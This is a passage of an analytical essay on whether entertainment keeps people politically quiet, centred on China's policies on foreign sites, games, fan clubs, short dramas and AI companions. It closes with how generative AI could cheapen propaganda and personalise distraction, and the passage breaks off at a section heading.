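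Suddenly blocking entertainment can backfire because it interrupts people's habits and friendships, which gives them a strong reason to learn a way around the block that same day. Once they know how, they can visit other banned sites with little extra effort. Hobbs and Roberts expect this effect mainly where the ban is abrupt, users have no good substitute and the risk of punishment is low. China slowed Google for several years before fully blocking it, which gave people time to move to domestic services, as Russia's gradual restrictions did. A government can also partly reverse the effect after a sudden block, as China did by making VPNs harder to use in the months after it blocked Instagram.

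The study only partly fits the idea that foreign entertainment had kept these users away from politics. Instagram had met their needs without leading them to banned sites, but Hobbs and Roberts did not show that people who lost it spent the freed time on news. They also measured what people read and discussed, but not whether anyone on the mainland joined a protest.

### Entertainment and belief in official messages

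Xia (2022), in *Amusing Ourselves to Loyalty?*, makes the stronger claim that entertainment erodes a civic skill, critical thinking, and so makes people easier to persuade with propaganda. In the Italian case, people who grew up with entertainment television became more open to anti-establishment populists. Xia expects similar people in China to become more loyal to the government, because the state dominates political messages there.

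The data come from a national survey of 2,347 people that Renmin University conducted in 2017. People who like variety shows may differ from others in many ways, so Xia used an instrumental variable, the number of online searches in each province for four popular variety shows between 2011 and 2017. A one-standard-deviation increase in interest in variety shows was associated with increases of about 19 percentage points in satisfaction with conditions in China and about 16 points in hostility to the West.

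Searches for a show are a much weaker instrument than hills that block a television signal. They reflect what people in a province already want, which may depend on their age, income or education, and these can also affect their politics. The survey covers thousands of people, but the searches vary only among some thirty provinces, so a few unusual provinces could have a large influence on the results. The estimated effects are also surprisingly large, given that years of West German television shifted East Germans' answers by only about 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

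There is even less evidence for the proposed mechanism. Xia found that people interested in entertainment also followed mainstream state media more. This might be because they watched more television, since Chinese stations carry both variety shows and official news. A direct test would have to measure whether entertainment made people worse at judging political claims and whether this made them believe propaganda.

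Xia found that provinces spent about 110 million yuan less on public security when variety shows took up one percentage point more of their television airtime. This could mean that amusement replaces some repression, which Saudi Arabia's record gave little reason to assume. Or broadcasters may show lighter programmes, and officials may spend less on policing, when a province is calm.

Experiments cast doubt on the related idea that making propaganda entertaining makes it more persuasive. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, analysed more than seven million posts by 96 state media and government accounts and found that the entertaining style had become much more common over the previous decade. They then tested the style on about 8,700 people. It made almost no difference when participants had to read the material, and it was counterproductive when they were free to leave,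 because people who wanted serious news lost interest.

Zhang and Liu tested brief exposure to particular articles, while Xia's theory concerns years of watching light programmes, so both could be right. Still, the experiments have the stronger design, because they randomly assigned what each participant saw. They are evidence that entertainment can reduce the audience for a government's own messages.

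### State videos on Douyin

On Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, government bodies compete directly with entertainers. In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* (2025), Lu, Pan and colleagues identified 21,408 accounts linked to the party or state, including those of fire brigades and drug rehabilitation centres. These accounts posted 5.14 million videos between June 2020 and June 2021, an average of about 240 each.

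Nearly 49% of this content was propaganda, which Lu and colleagues define as material meant to influence people in the government's favour. Much of it presented China as a moral society. Lu and Pan (2022) had earlier found that most videos from such accounts were unrelated to the government, the party or politics. The two findings are compatible because slightly more than half of the videos in the later study were not propaganda, and a video about a stranger's good deed can serve the government without mentioning it.

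King and colleagues found signs of direction from the top in Zhanggong, where commentators created 156 accounts in the month Xi Jinping called for better guidance of online opinion, compared with a monthly average of about eight. On Douyin, by contrast, 55% of the central accounts' videos that matched local ones had appeared locally first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*. Local videos also received more likes, shares and comments than central ones. Central officials seem to identify popular content and recirculate it.

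This approach is a response to personalised feeds. A recommender system, the software that chooses which items each user sees next, gives everyone different videos, so no single state broadcast reaches the whole public. Lu and colleagues argue that controlling the recommender system would not solve this problem, because people would swipe past state videos they found dull or spend less time on the app. Timed distraction should be harder with these feeds, since a burst of posts may never reach the people the government wants to distract, though news of a protest may not reach them either.

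The Douyin studies show what content the state supplies and which videos people react to. They do not measure beliefs or willingness to protest, so they are not evidence that the videos pacify people. The studies suggest that crowding out is a problem for the government too, because its messages have to compete with everything else in the feed.

### The timing of celebrity news

A popular suspicion is that officials release or promote celebrity scandals to bury bad political news. Coincidence alone would produce many apparent examples. Suppose that a major celebrity story has a 10% chance of breaking on any given day. The chance that at least one breaks during the three days after a political scandal is

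1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

More than a quarter of political scandals would then seem to have a convenient distraction, even if nobody planned one. A proper test would compare the dates of many political events with those of celebrity stories to see whether they coincided more often than this. It would also need evidence that officials influenced the timing, since editors may have their own reasons for running gossip.

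The government's public actions mostly count against the suspicion. In 2016 a film star's divorce dominated the news for weeks. Manya Koetse, who writes about Chinese social media, reported that the broadcasting regulator responded by announcing strict controls on programmes that hyped celebrities' private lives. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that in June 2017 the authorities shut down dozens of celebrity gossip accounts with tens of millions of followers. Shortly before, the internet regulator had told companies to promote "socialist core values" and stop the spread of vulgar content.

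A government that relied on gossip to keep people quiet probably wouldn't close so many of the accounts that supplied it, though it could disapprove of gossip in general and still use a particular scandal. Officials seem to value celebrities more for the audiences they can bring to government messages than for gossip. *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025) describes how celebrity accounts on Weibo help official content spread by reposting and commenting on it. The government has also restricted popular entertainment that it considers harmful, including games and short dramas.

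## China's limits on games, short dramas and AI companions

China's government closes celebrity gossip accounts, limits the hours when minors may play online games, licenses short video dramas, and regulates how chatbots may act as companions to their users. If entertainment keeps people quiet, a government that fears protest would seem to have little reason to restrict it.

The limits have four common explanations. Officials may want young people to be disciplined and productive. They may fear fan communities, which can raise money and mobilise members within hours. They may object to particular content rather than to amusement in general. Or they may be responding to parents who ask for limits.

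Each explanation predicts different rules. If officials were concerned about young people's time, they would limit hours, and only for minors. If they feared organised fans, they would regulate groups, leaders and fundraising, whatever the fans believed. If they cared mainly about content, they would ban some stories and pay for others. If they wanted to satisfy parents, they would put parents in control.

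### Hours of play for minors

In November 2019 the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses games, limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on ordinary days and three hours on holidays, with none between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. TechSpot reported that in September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The maximum for a normal week fell from at least 10.5 hours to three. Companies enforce the limits by checking players' names and identity numbers against a state database.

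School holidays make little difference to these limits. During the 2026 winter break, Tencent, China's largest games company, let minors play for an hour on 15 of the 29 evenings.

Other online entertainment has similar limits. Douyin set a 40-minute daily limit for users under 14 in September 2021, and in May 2022 regulators told livestreaming platforms to stop minors from sending money to performers. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that minors also may not use phones at school and that mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on.

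Officials have mostly justified the game limits on grounds of health and schoolwork. An early proposal appeared in a 2018 plan to reduce short-sightedness among children. In July 2021, weeks before it tightened the game limits, the government also banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects and told schools to set less homework. Together, the two policies look more like an attempt to bring children's free time under official guidance than simply an effort to make them study more.

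Adults may play for as long as they like. In December 2023 the regulator proposed restricting the rewards that games use to encourage daily play and spending. The rules would have affected adults too. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in a day, and a month later the draft disappeared from the regulator's website.

China's limits on games exempt adults. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020, so rules for minors did not apply to about 94% of that time. A government could hope that games keep adults quiet and still want children to play less. The limits are harder to reconcile with a plan to raise passive citizens. In Italy, the loss of civic skill appeared among people who had grown up with commercial television, so a government that wanted this effect would let children amuse themselves.

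### Whether heavy play fell

The best-known test of the limits found no evidence that they reduced heavy gaming. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, used 7.04 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion player profiles, recorded between August 2019 and January 2020 by Unity, whose software many studios use to build games. According to PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*, the researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week.

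After the 2019 rules took effect, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week as before. The margin of error ran from 1.139 to 1.141, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a factor of 2 would matter in practice, so they did not conclude that the rules had made heavy play noticeably worse. A further analysis that included the 2021 limits did not change the result.

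The main flaw is that the researchers did not know the players' ages, although the rules applied only to minors. If minors held 15% of the heavy-play accounts and all of them stopped, the total would fall by only 15%. By the researchers' own standard, that would probably have counted as no meaningful change. Even perfect obedience would have halved the total only if minors held at least half of the heavy-play accounts.

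The small rise does not prove that minors ignored the rules either. In the same example, a rise from 100 to 114 with all the minors gone would mean that heavy play among adults had grown by

114 ÷ 85 − 1 ≈ 34%.

That is a lot for a few months, so perfect obedience is unlikely, but a smaller fall among minors could easily go undetected. There were also far more profiles than China's 1.4 billion people, so many people must have had several. If each game had its own profile, someone who divided five hours a day among three games might not count as a heavy player.

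Tencent reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of playing time on its games in China in September 2021, the first month of the stricter limits, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Tencent had the age information that Zendle and colleagues lacked, but it would count a child playing on a grandparent's account as an adult. It also had a strong incentive to show the government that it was complying. In November 2022 an industry body linked to the regulator reported that more than 75% of young players spent under three hours a week on games, and that the problem of addiction was basically solved. Even by that figure, up to a quarter of young players may have been playing for longer than the rules normally allow.

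These findings are compatible. If minors accounted for only about 6% of play, Unity's totals would barely have changed had they all stopped playing. The limits probably reduced play on children's own accounts, at least after 2021. How much of that play moved to adults' accounts is unknown.

### What parents wanted

The 2021 notice cited strong complaints from parents, and a month earlier a state newspaper had called online games "spiritual opium". A government that holds no competitive elections can still gain from pleasing parents. Limiting children's games may earn it gratitude from parents who see more of their children, although no one has measured this well.

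China's game limits leave parents little choice. Parents cannot authorise two hours of play on a Saturday, so some lend their children an adult account. A policy meant only to satisfy parents would have let them set the limits themselves. Parents' worries probably made the limits popular and easier to impose, but they do not explain why every family has to follow the same timetable.

### The 2021 campaign against fan culture

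Fan communities pose a different problem for the government because their members act together. When hospitals in Wuhan ran short of protective equipment in early 2020, celebrity fan clubs bought supplies and delivered them within days. In April 2021, a Chinese fan club for Jimin, a singer in the South Korean band BTS, reportedly raised more than 2 million yuan (over $300,000) in an hour for his birthday.

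Fans could also be wasteful and abusive. In May 2021 fans of talent-show contestants bought large quantities of a sponsor's milk drinks to get the voting codes inside the caps, and a video showed people pouring the milk into a ditch. Beijing's broadcasting regulator halted the show before its final.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began a campaign against disorder among fans that June. In a notice of 27 August, it told platforms to abolish rankings of individual celebrities and stop variety shows from charging fans for votes. It barred minors from running fan groups or spending money to support their idols, and required every fan club account to have authorisation from the celebrity's agency. Platforms also had to dissolve groups devoted to fundraising or voting drives, and close forums where fans were likely to organise them. A week later the broadcasting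 regulator banned idol talent shows and told broadcasters to reject "effeminate" styles for men.

Several of these rules protect young people from commercial pressure, and the ban on "effeminate" men is about content. The rules on fan groups are the best evidence that officials feared organisation, because ending paid votes would have been enough to stop fans from wasting money on them. Making an agency answer for each fan club gives officials someone to hold responsible for what its members do, much as Saudi Arabia's licensing system does for public events.

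No major Chinese fan group is known to have turned against the government. In August 2019, fans flooded foreign social media with patriotic comments attacking the protests in Hong Kong, and state media praised them. But such loyalty may not reassure officials. A 2013 study of Chinese censorship by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts about events that could bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government.

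Officials have also become nervous about crowds with no political cause. In June 2024 four students in Zhengzhou cycled about 50 kilometres at night to the city of Kaifeng to eat soup dumplings, and others copied them. Local officials welcomed the riders at first. When tens of thousands made the trip on one weekend that November, the authorities closed cycle lanes and some universities restricted students from leaving campus. The traffic was a real problem, so these measures do not prove that officials feared the crowds for political reasons.

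Fear of the gathering effect therefore convincingly explains part of the fan campaign. It explains little about the game limits, since adults may team up and talk in online games at any hour.

### Licences for short dramas

Short dramas, also called micro-dramas, are serials with very brief episodes, usually watched on phones. CCTV+'s *China's micro-drama market doubles in 2025, reaching nearly 700 million viewers* (2026) puts their audience at about half of China's population. The broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, has tightened its supervision of them since 2022. The Xinhua reporter Wang Peng (2025) writes that one of the regulator's officials complained of misguided values and repetitive plots.

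In 2024 the regulator divided short dramas by cost. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that national officials supervised those costing over 1 million yuan (about $140,000), provincial officials supervised those costing 300,000 to 1 million, and platforms reviewed the rest.

New measures on short dramas took effect on 1 September 2026. The official text, in 新京报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026), covers serials with episodes shorter than 20 minutes on any screen, including in cars and on watches. It divides them into three classes and leaves the regulator to set the budget thresholds separately.

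| Class | Which dramas | Before filming | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Large budgets, or plots mainly about sensitive subjects | Registration and public notice | Licence from the national or a provincial regulator |
| Two | Medium budgets, ordinary subjects | Registration may be required | Official approval, usually provincial |
| Three | Low budgets, ordinary subjects | No registration | Review by the platform, which assigns a number |

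The sensitive subjects are politics, the military, diplomacy, national security, ethnic affairs, religion, the courts, the police and the party's relations with groups outside it. A drama mainly about any of these belongs in class one, however little it cost. Officials may consult other authorities before approving it, and the producer must register it again if the main characters or the direction of the story change. Platforms may not show a drama without a licence, approval or number.

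Article 25 bans 11 kinds of content, including incitement to ethnic hatred, mockery of revolutionary heroes, harm to minors, gambling, discrimination, "money worship" and extravagance. Producers and platforms must also put a visible label on every episode made with AI. TechNode notes that AI-made dramas were not previously subject to a tiered system.

Article 37 of the measures requires platforms to check their recommender systems regularly and forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, but defines neither term. The measures set no maximum viewing time. Article 37 also tells platforms to recommend "high-quality" dramas first. The same rule that protects viewers from manipulation therefore influences what they see, and the regulator has a large say in what counts as quality.

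Article 30 lets the regulator adjust how many short dramas platforms show, when they show them and which ones they promote. The regulator could use this power to distract people at sensitive times, but it did the opposite with television in August 2019. Ahead of the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic, it organised 100 days of patriotic series and told stations not to air light costume and idol dramas.

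### The June 2026 campaign and the subsidies

In early June 2026, the regulator ordered local authorities across the country to suspend or amend short dramas containing soft pornography, violent revenge or lavish displays of wealth. Nation Thailand's *China targets micro-dramas in nationwide content crackdown* (2026) reported that WeChat and Douyin had already removed such material. Later that month, the draft measures proposed a permanent ban on promoting money worship, according to Caixin's *China Proposes New Rules for Booming Micro-Drama Industry* (2026).

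If a government wants people to escape from their troubles, it is odd for it to target stories about secret billionaires. Officials objected that displays of wealth conflicted with "common prosperity", the policy of narrowing the gap between rich and poor. They may also have worried that such plots would make viewers resent the rich, as videos of politicians' children did in Nepal, but this is a guess.

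While officials were removing some dramas, they were subsidising others. Zhang Qiannan, in *China drafts micro-drama rules as users hit 696 million*, reports that 14 provinces offered subsidies or other support. Shanghai's programme for AI short dramas awards up to 3 million yuan to an outstanding drama, and a further 50% if it improves the city's image or helps tourism and other local business. The city also promises to review plans for ordinary dramas within two working days and finished ones within five. Officials in Fujian province have asked for dramas that encourage people to play sport and spend money on it. GMT8 Press' *The State Administration of Radio, Film, and Television has released the Micro-Drama* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the national regulator invited dramas about the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of 1934–35.

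Employment is another reason to support the industry. *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University study by Zhang Dandan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), estimates that short dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, or about 2.03 million when indirect jobs are included. The indirect figure depends on a multiplier and is less certain, but even the direct jobs would be hard to replace.

Short dramas are the clearest case of a government controlling content rather than quantity. Officials want more dramas, as long as the stories suit them. These dramas can still pacify viewers, because an approved drama takes up as much of an evening as a banned one and can crowd out news just as well.

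### Duties of AI companion services

The newest rules concern AI companions, chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The CAC and four other agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and that provide continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants, teaching and research tools are exempt if they do not provide such interaction.

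The measures reach far into product design, according to a full Japanese translation published by the law firm City-Yuwa. Companies may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be becoming dependent, the company must prominently remind them again that the replies come from an AI. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to prolong the conversation.

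A company that notices extreme emotions in a user must respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user appears at risk of suicide or serious financial loss, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, even with a parent's consent. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending. These rules give parents much more choice than the game limits do.

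Companies must assess the security of a companion service before launching it, after major technical changes, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They must send the provincial internet regulator a report covering training data, responses to users in crisis, hours of use, and the protection of minors and older people. App stores must check for the assessment before listing a service.

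Where no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), and the highest apply only when someone's life or health is harmed. These fines are trivial for a large company, so the power to stop it from registering new users or to close the service is a much stronger threat.

### From the draft to the final rules

The December 2025 draft was broader than the final measures and in some ways stricter. It covered AI that interacted emotionally with people, which could have included most chatbots. Singer and Sheehan thought its rule on training data would be the most burdensome for business, because companies would have needed each user's separate consent to train models on conversations. The final measures require such consent only for sensitive personal information.

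The draft also required a human to take over a conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan described this as logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make matters worse. The final version calls for "necessary" intervention instead, and drops a ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users.

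The draft would have let guardians allow minors to use emotional companions, but the final measures ban virtual partners and relatives for all minors. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in the newsletter of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that the final text also encourages more uses of companions, including childcare. The chapter on "service regulation" became one on "service promotion and regulation".

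These changes suggest that the government wants a larger companion industry but does not want children to form romantic attachments to its products, and that the concern about dependence is genuine. Singer and Sheehan write that the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai often comes up in Chinese policy discussions. California and New York, which have no system of political censorship, have passed comparable laws.

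### Protection and political control in the same articles

China puts user protection and political control in the same law, often in the same article. Xinhua (2026), writing in English, presented the measures on anthropomorphic AI services as a way to curb emotional dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the official aims, along with people's rights.

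| Article | Protection of users | Political control |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bans encouragement of suicide, emotional manipulation and harmful dependence | Bans incitement against the state, "historical nihilism" and content contrary to "core socialist values" |
| 11 | Requires lawful sources and security for training data | Requires training data to fit "core socialist values" |
| 12 | Makes companies collect users' ages and emergency contacts | Makes users register |
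| 22 | Requires security assessments for popular services | Also requires them when a service may affect national security |

"Historical nihilism" is the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Under the combined rules, the same inspection can cover a chatbot's response to a suicidal teenager and its answer to a question about the Tiananmen crackdown. A company that fails on either can lose its service, and users cannot keep one kind of protection without the other.

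The bans on political content are much older than the worry about companions, since similar rules already applied to chatbots in general. Control over the relationship between user and AI is new. Chen Zihan, writing in *Legal Daily* in November 2026, describes Chinese law as moving from regulating data and networks to regulating content, and then to regulating relations between people and AI. She argues that messages can each be lawful yet together manipulate the user, so regulators have to examine a product's design and purpose.

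The content explanation fits short dramas well, but her argument shows that it cannot account for a two-hour reminder or a rule about saying goodbye. Fear of organised fans cannot explain them either, since a companion normally talks to one person at a time. Concern for users, especially young ones, explains these parts of the measures best.

The duty to protect users also requires companies to monitor private conversations for signs of dependence or despair. Article 16 forbids companies to share these conversations with third parties without the user's consent, except where the law provides otherwise, and Chinese security law gives the authorities wide powers to demand data. The measures do not tell companies to report political opinions, but if a user complains to an AI companion about the government, the company knows who the user is and must keep records.

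## What AI changes

Earlier rulers gave everyone the same games or television channels. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, can make entertainment for one person and reply to what that person says. It also makes entertainment cheaper to produce, and a single chatbot can tell jokes, offer comfort and answer questions about politics. These changes could strengthen every way that entertainment pacifies people, but the evidence is very uneven. Researchers know a fair amount about AI and loneliness, less about feeds and political knowledge, and almost nothing about AI entertainment and protest.

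### Cheaper and more personal entertainment

A television network has to make programmes that millions of people will sit through. If a programme costs very little, it can be worth making for a small audience, perhaps eventually for one viewer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observed that people were already adopting AI-made stories, songs and pictures because they were cheap and easy to personalise, though the best human work was often better.

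AI-made short dramas are already common enough in China to have their own labelling rule. Cheaper production may loosen censorship there, because platforms review the cheapest dramas themselves. If AI turns a medium-budget drama on an ordinary subject into a low-budget one, officials no longer have to approve it, unless the regulator lowers its budget thresholds.

More entertainment doesn't necessarily crowd out politics, since an AI-made comedy may replace a human-made one. AI content would crowd out more politics if it kept people watching for longer or replaced the political items they now come across by accident.

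An experiment on social media feeds found the opposite of crowding out. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They asked randomly chosen participants to follow five creators from August to December 2024. Depending on the group, these creators discussed politics most of the time, occasionally, or almost never. To encourage viewing, they offered some participants in each group $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz on the creators' non-political content.

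By the end, people with quizzes on non-political creators reported spending about 13% more time on the three platforms than the control group. If light content crowded out politics, they should have known less about it, but they knew more. One reason may be that the extra time came at the expense of television, while social media carried some politics too. Among control participants who shared their YouTube histories, the median person watched 930 videos between mid-August and late December, and on average 7.4% of videos were political. A typical user therefore saw about

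930 × 7.4% ≈ 69

political videos, or one every two days, during an election campaign.

AI could remove this accidental exposure. Human creators sometimes bring up politics because they care about it, and their followers see it too. A system that generated videos for someone bored by politics would probably leave politics out. Chmel and colleagues studied human creators, so their finding may not apply to such a system.

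They also found no effect on voter registration, turnout, protest attendance or other political activity. This is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests. Each quiz group was designed to include one participant in thirteen, or about 363 people before dropouts, and the control group twice as many. Comparing groups this small could easily miss a fall in protest attendance from 12% to 8%. The 2024 election also had unusually high turnout, so the campaign may have drawn in people whom entertainment would have kept at home in a quieter year.

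### Companions and the escape effect

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult American internet users have significant emotional or social involvement with companion bots.

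People can use an AI companion without depending on it. In most of the countries Gallup surveyed, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

The escape effect would work only if companions made life more bearable, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with others who played word games. The chatbot made no significant difference to loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, its users had a stronger desire to connect socially than the word-game players, which would be unexpected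 if the chatbot had replaced human company.

Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study did not assign people to use a companion, so some may have turned to one because their friendships were already weakening. Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers said they could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

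Short videos may offer an easier escape than companions. In the Gallup survey, 72% of young people said they scrolled through short content online, and about six in ten said they often or always did so when lonely. People who scrolled to cope with loneliness found it almost as helpful as others found seeing someone in person. But these studies cover loneliness and well-being, not how people view their government.

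Unlike a video, an AI companion can respond to a user's particular complaint. Chinese companies must already respond to users' extreme emotions with calming messages. The rule protects people in distress, but a company could treat anger at a local official the same way. It is not known whether a calming reply would make anyone less likely to protest.

### Fewer people to organise with

An AI companion usually talks to one person at a time, whereas a stadium brings together thousands of people who may share a grievance. *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life* (de Alencar, 2025) argues that companions could weaken community bonds and collective action. They give affection without disagreement, so their users may lose practice in dealing with people who see things differently. The argument draws on philosophy and sociology, without data on political behaviour.

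A recent experiment provides some evidence that AI reduces human contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, and participants answered repeated surveys about their mood and social life.

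Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. In-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations, or from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Neither change is large. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or on how long they worked.

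About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected. Some participants said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. An assistant can therefore reduce contact between people even when they don't use it for entertainment.

The experiment may understate the effect on the most attached users, because it admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. It also cannot show whether seeing more of others makes people more willing to organise with them. Unions, parties and protest groups often recruit through acquaintances, such as a colleague who helps with a spreadsheet. Losing these small favours could therefore matter more for political organising than it seems, even if such colleagues never talk about politics.

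Personalised entertainment could also leave people with less in common. The Greens of Constantinople could chant together because they had all come to watch the same races. If everyone watches a different AI-made drama, there may be no large fan clubs for a government to fear. China's campaign against fan organisations would have fewer targets, although people could still form communities around a shared character or the tools they use to make videos.

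### The cost of changing the subject

Chinese officials wrote an estimated 448 million distracting posts a year by hand. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 60 tokens per post, the same output would take

448 million × 60 ≈ 27 billion tokens.

Prices differ greatly between models and change often, so the table uses round figures.

| Who writes the posts | Assumption | Cost |
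|---|---|---|
| A cheap model | $1 per million tokens | $27,000 |
| An expensive model | $10 per million tokens | $270,000 |
| People | One minute per post, at $5 an hour | $37 million |

People would need almost 7.5 million hours to write the posts, about what 3,700 full-time employees work in a year. The actual saving would be smaller, because the officials probably wrote the posts as part of their ordinary jobs. Someone would also have to check the model's work. If officials spent ten seconds on one post in every hundred, checking would take about 12,400 hours and cost $62,000, more than twice the cost of writing the posts with the cheap model.

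Publishing posts also requires accounts. The national estimate implies about 150 posts per account a year, so 448 million posts would need some 3 million accounts. AI would let each account post far more often, but accounts that post constantly are easy to recognise. A government that controls the platforms can obtain accounts more easily than a foreign propagandist can.

Even then, the government's posts may not reach anyone, since they made up only about 1 in 380 on Chinese commercial sites. To raise that to one in ten, the government would have to add about 8.9 billion posts to the 80 billion already there. The cheap model could write them for around $530,000, but posting them at the old rate per account would take 59 million accounts. That many posts could also make the sites so dull that people left.

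Getting people to believe posts is harder still, and nobody has shown that even the original posts distracted people. With AI, a government can try many versions at little expense and keep those that attract attention, but a post can attract attention without making people forget that the police have shot someone.

### Distraction timed by prediction

AI could also help a government choose when to distract people. In the Chinese district whose emails leaked, officials reacted to a riot after it had begun. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it pressures the government. They have policing in mind, but a government could use the same forecasts to decide when to promote distractions such as comedies.

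Protests are rare, so even a good forecast would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that protests break out on 1% of days in a given town, and that a system correctly warns of 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of quiet days. Over 10,000 days there would be 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

of the warnings would be right. Sending riot police to a quiet town is expensive and may provoke the protest it was meant to prevent. Recommending a few extra comedies costs almost nothing and is unlikely to annoy anyone. Imperfect prediction is therefore better suited to distraction than to repression.

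China's rules on short dramas already let the regulator adjust when platforms show them, but there is no evidence that it has used forecasts of unrest to do so. This would be hard to detect on a personalised feed, because researchers would need viewing records from many users, which platforms seldom share.

### A system that both entertains and informs

A chatbot can move between comedy and news in one conversation, whereas television viewers could usually tell when one ended and the other began. In the Gallup survey, 82% of young people had used AI to look up information, far more than had used it as a companion. Whoever controls the chatbot can therefore influence what young people learn as well as how they pass the time.

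In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) explain how governments and companies can censor AI through alignment, the methods for making AI behave as its developers intend. Censors can remove material from a model's training text, which is expensive but has deep effects. They can train the model further to prefer some answers and refuse others. They can also give it hidden instructions each time someone uses it, which is cheap and easy to change but has shallower effects.

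China systematically controls what chatbots say about politics. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek decline to discuss the Tiananmen massacre and promote the party's position on Taiwan. Some Western models also censor their answers to prompts in simplified Chinese, because much of their training text in that language is government-influenced.

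When an AI refuses to answer, people can at least tell that something is missing. A user who never asks about politics gets no such warning from a companion that never brings it up. If the companion also kept that user amused, the user would have even less reason to look for blocked news than the students in Beijing had.

A companion could also be unusually persuasive when it mentioned politics. In the American experiment, people rated creators who only occasionally discussed politics as more trustworthy and informative. Chmel and colleagues think each political video from these creators had a larger effect than one from a mainly political creator. Persuasion seemed strongest among people who felt close to the creators they followed. A companion that has talked with someone for months about films and heartbreak might gain similar trust, though this is only an analogy.

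It is too early to know whether chatbots cause a loss of civic skill. In Italy, that loss showed up in adults who had watched entertainment television as children, and ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries that people will stop learning skills in which AI outperforms them. A two-week experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers a small hint of this. Two weeks after it ended, people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives. But these results are self-reported feelings rather than test scores, and the difference had not appeared when the experiment ended.

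AI helps rulers least with the gratitude effect. Unlike an emperor's games or a Saudi festival, a video on a private company's app does not remind people of the ruler. A government could have a chatbot praise it, but users might notice and trust the chatbot less. The government could also lose support by taking away a popular AI companion.

### What governments do with AI now

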